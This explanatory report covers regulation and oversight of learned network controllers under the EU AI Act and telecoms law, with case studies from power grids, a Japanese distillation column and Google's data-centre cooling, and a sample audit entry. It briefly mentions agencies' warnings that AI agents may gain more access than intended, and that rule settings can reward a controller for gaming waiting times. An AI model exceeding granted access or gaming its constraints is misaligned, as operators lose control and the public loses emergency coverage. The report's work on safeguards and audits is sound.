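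An outside authority can approve a controller before use, enforce a duty of care, require a report after an incident, or order the operator to stop. Under a duty of care, the operator must take suitable precautions but makes the first judgement about what they are. Suppose a controller is about to switch off the only cell in a valley. Only prior approval would have made an outsider consider that risk beforehand. A duty of care can still change what the operator does, because a regulator may later ask how it tried to prevent the outage.

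### Is a network optimiser high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Sharma considers AI that manages critical telecoms infrastructure "likely high-risk". The argument goes like this:

1. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk.
2. A network optimiser manages critical digital infrastructure.
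3. A network optimiser is therefore high-risk.

Public mobile networks can count as critical digital infrastructure, so the second step is true but incomplete. It omits the words "safety component", and an optimiser can manage a network without being a safety component.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, revised the definition of the term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. As under the original Act, it also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

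A supplier designs an energy-saving controller to cut power use, so it has no safety purpose. Its classification depends on what happens when it malfunctions. In a city centre where the controller can switch off only spare capacity cells, a malfunction slows downloads. If the same controller can switch off the only cell in a valley, a malfunction could stop someone calling an ambulance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view, listing AI that optimises a network or predicts its load as not high-risk. To count as high-risk, a system would have to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, as a fire-alarm controller does in a cloud computing centre. A mobile cell stays physically intact when it is switched off, so on this reading a controller that wrongly switches one off would not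 be high-risk, even if it leaves an area without service.

This reading is open to challenge. Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure *or* the health and safety of people and property. The Commission's draft, published in May, also predates the July amendment, which confirmed that an optimiser still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

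The draft is stricter about road traffic. It classes an intelligent traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances, but it does not class a system that could stop people calling an ambulance as high-risk. The best justification for the difference is probably that faulty traffic lights can also cause collisions directly, while a missing cell does harm only if someone needs help and has no other way to call.

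The Commission's guidelines will not settle whether a controller is high-risk. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 (Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa, *Classification of high risk AI systems*, 2026). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Under the amended text of the AI Act, an energy saver that can control only spare capacity cells is probably outside the high-risk class, but there is a reasonable case for including one that can remove an area's last emergency coverage.

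A learned model that stops other controllers from removing emergency coverage fits the definition more easily, because its purpose is to prevent harm to people. It might still fail the Commission's test of physical integrity. If engineers wrote the same safeguard as a fixed rule, it would probably not be an AI system, since the Act does not cover software that only follows rules people have defined.

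An operator could therefore have an unregulated optimiser and a regulated safety check. This gives it a reason to write the safety check as a fixed rule, which would also be easier to verify. A fixed rule might help keep the optimiser outside the high-risk class, because the European Commission would consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

### The operator's status and the supplier's label

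Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk in this area only if the company using it is a "critical entity", a status that EU governments give to providers of essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it has this status, and can instead use the purchase contract to require compliance with the high-risk rules. Customers may be unable to find out which rules apply to the network they use.

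A system remains high-risk even if an engineer approves every action, because the European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, which human approval does not change. The Act exempts some systems on its list that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for critical infrastructure, since a system that directly protects such infrastructure does more than a preparatory task.

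A supplier cannot avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents. If one language-model agent chooses which cells must stay on for emergency calls, another checks the choice and a third carries it out, the Commission would assess all three as one system. It would exempt a part only if that part was truly separable and did not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as radio equipment, but only if an outside body must check the product. Under the European Union's amendment, a check required solely because of radio spectrum or interference no longer counts, unless health and safety are also affected. This makes it harder to class a sleep controller as high-risk just because it runs in a base station.

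The supplier's description of its product matters too, because the provider determines a system's intended purpose. If a supplier sells a controller only for saving energy and an operator uses it to decide which cells must stay on for emergency calls, the operator may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

The original supplier would normally have to give the operator technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Under the amended Act, it does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one. An operator should therefore check for this restriction before giving a controller a new task.

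### The duties on a high-risk controller

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When an operator buys a ready-made rApp, the supplier is usually the provider and the operator is the deployer. Deutsche Telekom would probably have both roles for RAN Guardian if that agent were high-risk. It would then need a written agreement covering the information and technical access it needs to comply from Google, which supplies the underlying model.

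| Duty | Who has it | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Which remaining risks are acceptable, and what thresholds the tests use |
| Logging | Provider builds it in; both keep the logs they control for at least six months | Much of what each entry contains |
| Human oversight | Provider designs it; deployer assigns the people | Whether anyone approves individual actions |
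| Registration | Provider, at national level for critical infrastructure | Nothing, once it accepts that the system is high-risk |
| Incident reporting | Provider; deployer must inform the provider and the authority | Its first view of whether an event meets the definition |

The risk management duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring an impact limit. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, reduce them and test the system against thresholds chosen in advance. For a sleep controller, a threshold could be the maximum number of people who may lose emergency coverage, but the Act doesn't set that number.

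Human oversight means that people must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum time for each decision, and an operations centre with a working stop button could comply without approving any sleep commands in advance.

An operator also has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the controller. If the operator has reason to believe that the controller endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. National authorities can order a company to correct a dangerous system or withdraw it from use, but only after somebody has noticed the danger.

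The definition of a serious incident may exclude many outages, because it covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". The Rogers outage may not have met that test, since service returned after about 26 hours. The definition also covers a death or serious harm to health, even if the system caused it only indirectly, so a failed emergency call could qualify. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident, but only two days for irreversible disruption and ten for a death. Providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have less to report under the Act.

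### Who checks that the provider has complied

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so even a high-risk controller can go into service without outside approval. The provider checks its own quality system, documentation and design process against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The Act requires an independent body to assess some biometric systems, but not network controllers.

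A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a controller keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This in effect lets the provider assess a range of future policies in advance.

A provider that decides its optimiser is not a safety component avoids these duties and doesn't have to register the decision. An authority can challenge the decision later, but only if it learns that the controller exists. A provider could also misclassify a controller in good faith. For example, it might assess an energy saver on a city network, then sell it to an operator whose cells don't overlap, where switching one off would leave a gap in coverage.

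Technical standards should eventually help providers check their own compliance. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duties once the EU has published the standard in the Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

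A quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it is unlikely to specify how to test a controller that puts radio cells into sleep mode. The duties on systems in Annex III still start on 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates will not move if the standards are late again.

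Systems already in use on those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator therefore has a reason to install a controller in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Retraining may lead to disputes about what counts as a design change, because a supplier could argue that new weights in the same neural network leave its design unchanged, even if the controller now switches off different cells.

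### Telecoms law

Telecoms rules apply whether or not the AI Act classes a controller as high-risk. They cover the network's reliability, so an outage matters to the regulator whether a controller or a person's mistake caused it. The table compares the main requirements of the EU's NIS2 directive on network and information security, UK law and the US regulator, the FCC.

| | EU (NIS2) | UK | US (FCC) |
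|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of a controller | No | No | No |
| Duty of care | Appropriate and proportionate measures | Appropriate and proportionate measures | More specific duties, such as those on 911 calls |
| Reporting | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report a month later | Incidents with a significant effect | Notice of a large outage within 120 minutes, final report within 30 days |
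| Power to intervene | Binding instructions, orders to stop a breach, fines | Assessments, directions, fines | Investigations, orders, fines |

In October 2024, NIS2 replaced the security rules in the EU's telecoms code. It covers faults as well as attacks, because its definition of security includes the availability of a service. Under NIS2, an operator's management body must approve the measures for managing these risks, and its members can be liable for failures. 3GPP does not specify an approver inside the company.

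A board that approves a measure need not also approve the settings under it. It could approve a policy that "automated changes must have proportionate limits" without ever learning that the sleep controller is allowed to put 5,000 users at risk at once. For the approval to be meaningful, the operator's engineers would have to give the board that figure, with an example of what it could mean for customers.

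### Ofcom's guidance on change and automation

In the UK, operators have a legal duty to take appropriate and proportionate measures, and Ofcom, the regulator, expects them to "have regard to" the more detailed advice in its *Resilience guidance*. In earlier guidance on the same duties, Ofcom initially left operators to work out how the law affected them. It can require an operator to undergo an assessment and pay for it. An operator may therefore choose its own limits for a sleep controller but should expect to have to justify them.

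Ofcom's updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers covers change management and the risks of automation and AI, according to the trade body Comms Council UK (*Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers*, 2026). The trade body says Ofcom expects clear accountability from the board down and will use the guidance as a starting point for enforcement. Ofcom also wants operators to consider user-hours lost when deciding where to invest in resilience.

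Ofcom's *Network and service resilience guidance for communication providers* addresses the risk that a remote change will cut off both customers and the engineers trying to reverse it. If many sites lost contact at once, sending engineers to them could take days. Ofcom expects operators to keep management traffic separate from customer traffic and to consider a physically separate management network. This separation could have helped Rogers, whose engineers could not reach their equipment.

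Although Ofcom treats automation as a risk, it also expects some core systems to switch to a backup automatically, without waiting for a person. Operators should test these mechanisms under realistic load, and technical staff should fully understand them. Full understanding may be difficult if the mechanism is a learned policy, because staff can see little of why a neural network makes a particular choice.

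Where appropriate, operators should also tell customers about risks arising from the network's design and operation. This could reasonably include telling a hospital that software may switch off nearby cells at night, although the guidance does not give that example.

For voice calls, Ofcom's General Conditions place a stricter duty on UK operators, who must take all necessary measures to provide the fullest possible availability of service and uninterrupted access to the emergency services. An operator could defend slower downloads as proportionate to the energy saved, but would find it much harder to defend a sleep rule that removed a village's only way to call 999.

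### What US outage reports can miss

Under the FCC's long-standing rules, a mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. An hour-long outage affecting 5,000 people comes to 300,000 user-minutes, a third of the threshold. Separate rules for emergency-call facilities can require operators to report smaller outages.

To estimate the number of mobile users affected, the operator multiplies the number of disabled cell sites by its average number of users per site. If the average is 1,500, an outage at one site reaches the threshold after ten hours. Suppose a controller wrongly switched off the only site in a valley for four hours every night. Each outage would fall below the threshold, so the operator would not have to report any of them to the FCC under this threshold, even if they continued for a year.

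The threshold keeps the FCC from receiving thousands of reports about minor faults, but it also makes a lack of reports poor evidence that a controller is safe. A separate rule requiring reports of repeated outages at one site, especially where no other network provides coverage, would reveal more of the harm that an automated controller can cause.

### Should a regulator approve controllers first?

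Many of the people who choose and review sleep thresholds inside an operator have energy targets to meet, but a regulator does not. The operator also bears only part of the harm when an emergency call fails. An outside reviewer could also question a tool such as Rogers' risk algorithm, which lowered a risk rating because earlier changes had succeeded.

A regulator can also see risks that no single operator can. Suppose two operators each have one cell in the same valley, and each puts its cell to sleep at two in the morning, relying on the other to carry emergency calls. Each decision looks safe alone, but together they leave the valley without coverage. A regulator with both coverage maps could find the gap and require one of the cells to stay on. It could also notice when several operators have installed the same controller with the same bad default.

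Reviewing every version would be slow, however. Suppose a country has four operators, each with five learning controllers updated monthly. The regulator would have to review 240 versions a year. At three weeks of work per version, it would need about 16 full-time reviewers. Delays would hold back safety fixes as well as new features. As with slow change boards, they could also encourage larger and riskier releases.

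Expertise is another difficulty, because a regulator's staff would find deep RL controllers as hard to test as a change board would. They might also depend on the supplier's simulator and data. Regulators can hire specialists, as Canada's did when it had Xona Partners review the Rogers outage, but reviewing one failure after it happened is easier than predicting how a controller will behave on a network it has not controlled before.

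Regulatory approval could also make it less clear who is responsible for a failure. After an outage, the operator might argue that the regulator had accepted the controller, and the regulator would have to investigate a decision it had helped make. The law could state that approval does not relieve the operator of its duties, but engineers might still check a controller less carefully if they believed someone else had already checked it.

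If the regulator had to approve each model, it would run into all these problems. If it approved a limit on what the controller may do instead, the approval would last through many updates. A limit that protects emergency coverage would suit a telecoms regulator's skills, since regulators already check coverage when they enforce radio licence conditions. The operator would have to show that neither the controller nor any later version could break the limit.

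For other high-impact actions, a regulator could require notice instead of approval. An operator would submit the permitted actions, the impact limit and the name of the person responsible, and could go ahead unless the regulator objected within a set time. Germany's IT security law of 2021 similarly required telecoms network operators to notify the interior ministry before first using a critical component, and gave the ministry two months to forbid its use. The ministry was assessing national security, so the law is a precedent for the procedure but not for judging whether a learned policy works.

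Requiring operators only to notify the regulator would take fewer reviewers, because the regulator could choose which submissions to examine. The regulator would also know where learning controllers were in use, which it may otherwise discover only after an outage. But an overworked regulator might let almost everything through. For the few actions that could remove an area's last emergency coverage, a fixed prohibition is safer, because it does not depend on someone reading a submission in time.

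## Approval in power grids, industrial plants and data-centre cooling

Companies outside telecoms have already decided what a learning controller may do to equipment that other people depend on. A chemical plant in Japan has run one for more than four years, and Google gave one control of data-centre cooling in 2018. Researchers have trained many more on simulated power grids. The table compares these cases on four questions.

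| | Simulated power grid | Distillation column | Google's cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Switch one line and reconfigure one substation per step | Set two valves | Change cooling settings |
| What effect is allowed? | Short overloads, but no customer cut off | Liquid level within 5 per cent of its target | Conditions within limits set by data-centre staff |
| Who agreed? | The competition's designers | The plant's owner, with the supplier | Google |
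| Who can stop it? | Nobody; the simulator ends the run | Plant staff, or a separate safety system | Data-centre staff |

### The rules of a simulated grid

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, set up the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions and Grid2Op, the open-source simulator they use. A transmission line that carries too much current overheats, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload too.

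A controller can relieve an overloaded line by rerouting power. It can switch lines on or off, or change how they connect at a substation, where each line can attach to either of two busbars (metal bars that join equipment together). It can also change the output of power stations, which costs money. *PowRL* (2022) describes a controller built for a competition grid with 36 substations, 59 lines and 22 generators. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) counts 66,918 possible substation actions on a grid that also has 59 lines.

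These are typical rules, mostly from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023). Some values differ between competitions.

| Rule | Typical setting |
|---|---|
| Actions in each five-minute step | One substation and one line |
| Wait before changing the same substation again | 15 minutes |
| Small overload | The controller has 10 minutes to fix it before the line disconnects |
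| Current above 150 per cent of a line's rating | The line disconnects at once and can return after 50 minutes |
| End of the run | Demand goes unmet, a generator disconnects or part of the grid becomes isolated |

Limiting the controller to one substation per step greatly reduces the number of permitted actions. A substation with six connections has 2⁵, or 32, distinct arrangements, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. If all 36 substations were like this, a controller that changed one at a time would choose among 1,152 arrangements, while one that could change them all at once would choose among 32³⁶, a 55-digit number.

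Waiting times protect equipment from wear, as *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains, but they can distort a controller's behaviour. *Managing power grids through topology actions* criticises the competition's rules for setting different waits after forced disconnections and after those the controller made itself. With the settings in the table, a controller might do better to switch off an overloaded line and restore it after 15 minutes than to let the protection disconnect it for 50. A telecoms operator that sets different waiting times for its sleep controller and its load balancer could create a similar incentive.

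An action that these rules permit can still black out a town. The simulator calculates the new power flows only after the action, and ends the run if customers lose supply. During training, this teaches a controller to avoid blackouts, but on a real grid the check would come after the damage was done. A company using such a controller would need to predict the power flows before each action and block any action that would cut off customers, as a shield does.

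The designers of the 2019 test grid also chose its line limits to suit a competition. The grid had no thermal limits of its own, so they set values that produced overloads hard enough to be interesting but mostly solvable. The constrained lines were overloaded 3 per cent of the time when the controller did nothing, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). On a real grid, engineers rate each line according to its equipment and the temperatures it can withstand. A good competition score therefore shows that a controller can reroute power well, but not that anyone responsible for a real line would accept the risk.

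Learned controllers don't clearly score better either. *Managing power grids through topology actions* found that a rule-based controller and an RL controller performed about equally well, although the RL controller needed much less computing time. The study had improved the rule-based controller's performance by 27 per cent, mainly by making it prefer actions that would keep the grid stable if any one line failed. Where decisions are minutes apart, a grid company might reasonably choose the rule-based controller because its engineers can read the rules.

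### Between the simulator and the control room

The Grid2Op simulator shows a controller the complete state of the grid at every step. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, in the competitions, the simulator also handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand. Control-room staff have to manage both themselves, while also dealing with missing measurements, repair crews working on lines and neighbouring grids that react to every change.

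On real power grids, some equipment acts without human approval when there is no time to get it. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and automatic controls adjust power stations every few seconds. But most of these systems follow fixed rules or equations, so engineers can work out in advance how the equipment will respond to a particular fault.

Grid companies have been more cautious with learned models. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Software gives control-room staff recommendations in real time, and the staff decide what to do. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support staff in real time. This funding does not authorise the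 tools to switch lines by themselves.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards for the grid. Its chief executive, Jim Robb, considers it critical to understand both the benefits and the risks as utilities adopt more AI, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. NERC is a founding member of the initiative, SAFERai.power, along with more than two dozen other organisations, including grid companies, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, leads it.

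The members plan a framework that covers autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use, so that a tool for summarising reports would face less scrutiny than one that switches power lines. They also plan templates in which the supplier and the utility each document the risks. Telecoms operators could use similar templates, because a supplier knows how it trained a controller and an operator knows which cells have no neighbour. The templates would not determine who has the authority to accept the risks.

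NERC's existing rules on changes can miss an update to an AI model. One standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software, network ports and security patches on important systems, and to authorise any departure from it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing the baseline. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with services to sell, but its point clearly holds when a model runs on the supplier's computers, because the utility's own software can stay the same while the recommendations change.

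### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

The best-documented example from an industrial plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials later took over the business. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the learning controller. Almost all the public evidence comes from these companies. The most detailed recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, appeared in Yokogawa-sponsored coverage.

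A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Staff at Yokkaichi had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to make up any shortfall. Rain or a change in air temperature could upset the balance. Conventional automatic control had not been able to maintain it, so staff adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

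ENEOS chose a task that its existing controls handled badly. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, told a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. As a result, the controller was allowed to set only the two valves, and the rest of the plant stayed under the existing control system.

The companies introduced the controller in stages:

1. They built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning.
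2. Engineers compared its choices with past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred.
3. They checked it against live data and asked whether experienced staff were satisfied with its instructions. If they could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training.
4. For six months, staff reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted valve settings by hand.
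5. The controller then set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block actions when certain conditions are not met, stayed in place.

Yokogawa proposed and built the controller, while JSR provided the plant data, chose the problem, evaluated the controller's safety and considered what safety systems it would need (Yokogawa, 2022). The company whose workers and plant were at risk therefore made the safety assessment, although it presumably relied on Yokogawa's knowledge of the controller. The companies have not published the assessment or named the person who signed it.

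From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 840 hours. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and the column made no product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of further testing, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. It also reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. That comparison covers the steam that staff had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use.

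If the controller acted every 15 minutes, as the staff had, it made 3,360 decisions in those 35 days. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,100, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming independent decisions. The years since are much better evidence because, according to Sakura, the controller has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

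### Who felt able to stop it

Plant staff could switch the controller off and return to normal control. In Yokogawa's interview *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's team recalled that staff phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it. The controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

These calls show that a stop button is not enough, because staff who could stop the controller were apparently unsure whether they were allowed to, or at least wanted someone to share the decision. The lack of manual takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems, because some staff wanted to intervene and did not. An operator that gives its operations centre a similar control should state in writing that anyone on shift may use it without asking, and that nobody will be blamed for a stop that proves unnecessary.

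The companies' accounts of the model's versions are also hard to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says one benefit was that the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a maintenance shutdown. In the later interview article, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would have worked but the engineers improved it anyway. Neither account explains whether the new version went through another six months of review.

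### Management of change

Chemical plants handle such questions through a general procedure called management of change. It exists partly because of the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. Workers had removed a damaged reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, without a proper engineering review of the design.

The US federal rule on process safety requires companies that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating methods. Before a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The company must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts. The rule is an example of the method, but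 Japan's own rules applied at Yokkaichi.

The procedure exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump with the same specification as the old one. A retrained controller should rarely qualify, because it may set the valves differently in a cold week even if its inputs, outputs and file format are the same as the previous version's. A matching specification does little to show that the two versions are equivalent unless it covers how the controller behaves.

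Management of change also requires engineers who alter the plant to ask whether the controller is still suitable, even if its software has not changed. In a mobile network, engineers who remove a mast should ask the same question about every sleep controller that relied on that mast for coverage.

Like a telecoms change board, the procedure can become slow, which gives staff a reason to describe changes as replacements in kind. Its advantage over Rogers' old risk algorithm is that it mainly tests whether something differs from the approved design, rather than whether earlier changes succeeded.

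### A safety system that does not trust the controller

Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed threshold, this system might shut off the feed and the heat. It responds the same way whether the cause was a learning controller, a broken pump or a person's mistake. Yokogawa describes a control system that can operate alongside safety instrumented systems, emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. Sakura told the conference that the AI model was never the only safety barrier.

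Independence matters more than the quality of either system alone. Suppose a controller lets pressure reach the threshold once every ten years, and the safety system fails on 1 per cent of these occasions. A dangerous failure would then happen about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the high-pressure events come from a faulty sensor that both systems use, and that the safety system always misses those. The rate becomes

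0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year

or about once in 92 years. Sharing one sensor makes the plant almost eleven times as dangerous, even though the safety system works as well as before on everything else.

The threshold can also be simple because the plant has a safe state that does not depend on the controller's task. Stopping a column wastes product and may damage equipment, and the shutdown needs careful design. But once the feed and heat are off, staff have time to find the fault.

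### Two layers of checks on Google's cooling

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, started with a system that only made recommendations. In 2016 it reported cutting the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Two years later, Google described a version that controlled cooling directly at several data centres:

1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and looked for the most efficient one within the safety constraints.
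3. The system discarded actions about which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits written by data-centre staff.
4. It sent the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

The second check protected the building from faults in the cloud software or in transmission. If the AI system broke a constraint or lost its connection, the local system returned to its ordinary rules, and staff could switch out of AI control at any time. Google had also confined the AI system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

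Google reported that savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months, as the system gathered more data. DeepMind's researchers reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from live trials at two other facilities in 2022. In 2024 Meta reported that an RL controller trained in a simulator had cut the energy used by cooling fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in a pilot. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the controllers. Phaidra, whose founders include former DeepMind staff, now sells learned cooling control to data centres.

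Data-centre cooling gives engineers more room for error than most parts of a telecoms network. Temperatures usually take minutes to become dangerous, which leaves time for ordinary rule-based controls to take over. If those fail too, servers can slow down or switch off, and a company with several data centres can often move the work elsewhere. Someone calling an ambulance depends on the network coverage where they are.

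### Advice from the cyber agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary joint advice for companies that use AI to run physical equipment, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed first. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), defines operational technology as programmable systems that interact with the physical world, such as industrial controls.

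Much of the agencies' advice matches practice at Yokkaichi and Google. They advise companies to test a system away from live equipment first, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and make sure that they, not the supplier, can disable AI features. Companies should also log the AI system's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators don't confuse it with a person or another machine. The agencies want suppliers to notify customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

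The agencies are more cautious about direct control than either company was. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. They do not ban such control, and they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

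Human oversight has drawbacks that the agencies partly acknowledge. False alarms distract staff, and people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. At Yokkaichi, staff used to adjust the column every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, a new employee may never have done this, so a company that relies on staff to take over manually has to keep them in practice.

The document's version history lists only the first edition. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released separate guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They warn of agents gaining more access rights than intended and of gaps in accountability. Both risks apply to a language-model agent with a general tool for configuring a network.

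### What a telecoms network can borrow

Google's two layers of checks transfer well to mobile networks. The slower RIC could check a sleep command against the operator's limits, and the base station could check it again against a short local list of cells that must stay on. The controller should not have permission to change that list. Engineers could keep the two checks independent by compiling the list from drive tests or call records instead of the RIC's coverage map.

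The six months of manual entry at Yokkaichi are harder to copy. At one review every 15 minutes, staff there would have considered about 17,500 recommendations. A sleep rApp for 5,000 cells makes that many decisions in less than an hour. An operator could run the same kind of trial on 40 cells between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. and have engineers examine a sample of each night's 640 decisions the next morning. This would reveal common mistakes, but the 40 cells may be poor evidence about the other 4,960, a problem that doesn't arise with a column that has only two valves.

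Telecoms networks cannot rely on an independent shutdown as industrial plants do, because a network that carries emergency calls has no safe off state. A plant's safety system can respond to almost any serious fault by stopping the process. A mobile network that did the same would cause the harm it was meant to prevent, as AT&T's did in 2024 when it disconnected everyone to contain an error. Power grids have the same problem, because their protection systems can disconnect a damaged line, but customers still need the power, and sending it through other lines may overload those lines.

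An operator can shut down the controller independently. A separate system, with its own measurements and its own connection to the base stations, could withdraw the controller's access rights when calls start to fail and then apply a fallback. Choosing that fallback takes more thought than closing a valve, because waking every cell is usually best but could be harmful during a power cut. A site with an 8-kilowatt-hour battery can run for four hours if only its coverage cell is on and draws 2 kilowatts. If waking the capacity cells doubles the load, the battery lasts two hours, and people in the area lose emergency calls sooner.

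A network therefore needs several approved fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them. The rule should be simple and work without the controller. For the battery example, it could be "wake every cell at a site on mains power, but keep only the coverage cell on at a site running on batteries". Radio engineers would need to agree the rule with the people responsible for power and for emergency calls, and test it before the controller goes live.

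## Auditing whether a controller kept to its limits

After a power cut, a regulator might ask whether an operator's software followed the battery rule and kept only the coverage cells on. The records may show that it did so at every site. People in one village may still have lost emergency calls because the rule didn't suit their site, and the engineer who wrote the rule may have had no authority to set it. An audit of a learning controller therefore has to answer three separate questions:

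1. Did each action stay within the limits?
2. Were the limits adequate?
3. Did someone with the authority to approve the limits do so?

If the log of every action, measurement and limit is complete and correct, an auditor can calculate whether each action was in the permitted action set for the state of the network at that moment, and whether its effect stayed within the impact limit.

The same log can't show whether a cap suits the area. Two operators that both cap the number of users at risk at 500 could have identical logs, even if one serves a city with overlapping coverage and the other a valley with no rival network. To judge whether a cap is suitable, an auditor needs coverage maps of all the networks in the area, records of failed emergency calls, and customer complaints.

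Two operators' logs might both show that an account called "radio-admin" entered a controller's limit. At one operator, the account belongs to a manager whom the board has authorised to set such limits, while at the other, a supplier's engineer used it during installation. An auditor would need staff records and the operator's written rules on who may approve what to tell these cases apart.

A controller can pass one of these audits and fail another, because an authorised manager can approve a dangerous cap, and a controller can exceed a needlessly strict one without harming anybody.

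### One entry for one sleeping cell

An audit record is stored evidence that lets an outsider reconstruct what a controller did, what information it used and under whose authority it acted. The table shows an invented entry for a controller that may put cells 12, 15 and 31 to sleep at night while the load on their coverage cells is below 40 per cent. The operator limits the total number of users at risk from all changes in progress to 500.

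| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | Tuesday, 2:15:00 a.m.; decision 48,213 |
| Model | Sleep policy version 4, with the digital fingerprint of its file |
| Rules in force | Permitted action set version 7; impact limits version 3 |
| Inputs | Cell 12: 60 phones. Cell 15: 140 phones. Their coverage cells: 24 and 29 per cent load. Already at risk elsewhere: 340 users |
| Proposed action | Put cells 12 and 15 to sleep |
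| Check results | Action set: pass. Users at risk: 540, fail. Cell 12 alone: 400, pass |
| Executed action | Put cell 12 to sleep and leave cell 15 on |
| Authority | The head of radio engineering approved the action set and the cap on 2 March, under a board delegation, until 2 June |
| Outcome | Base station confirmed the change at 2:15:04. 59 phones moved and one lost its connection. Coverage cell at 36 per cent load at 2:30 |

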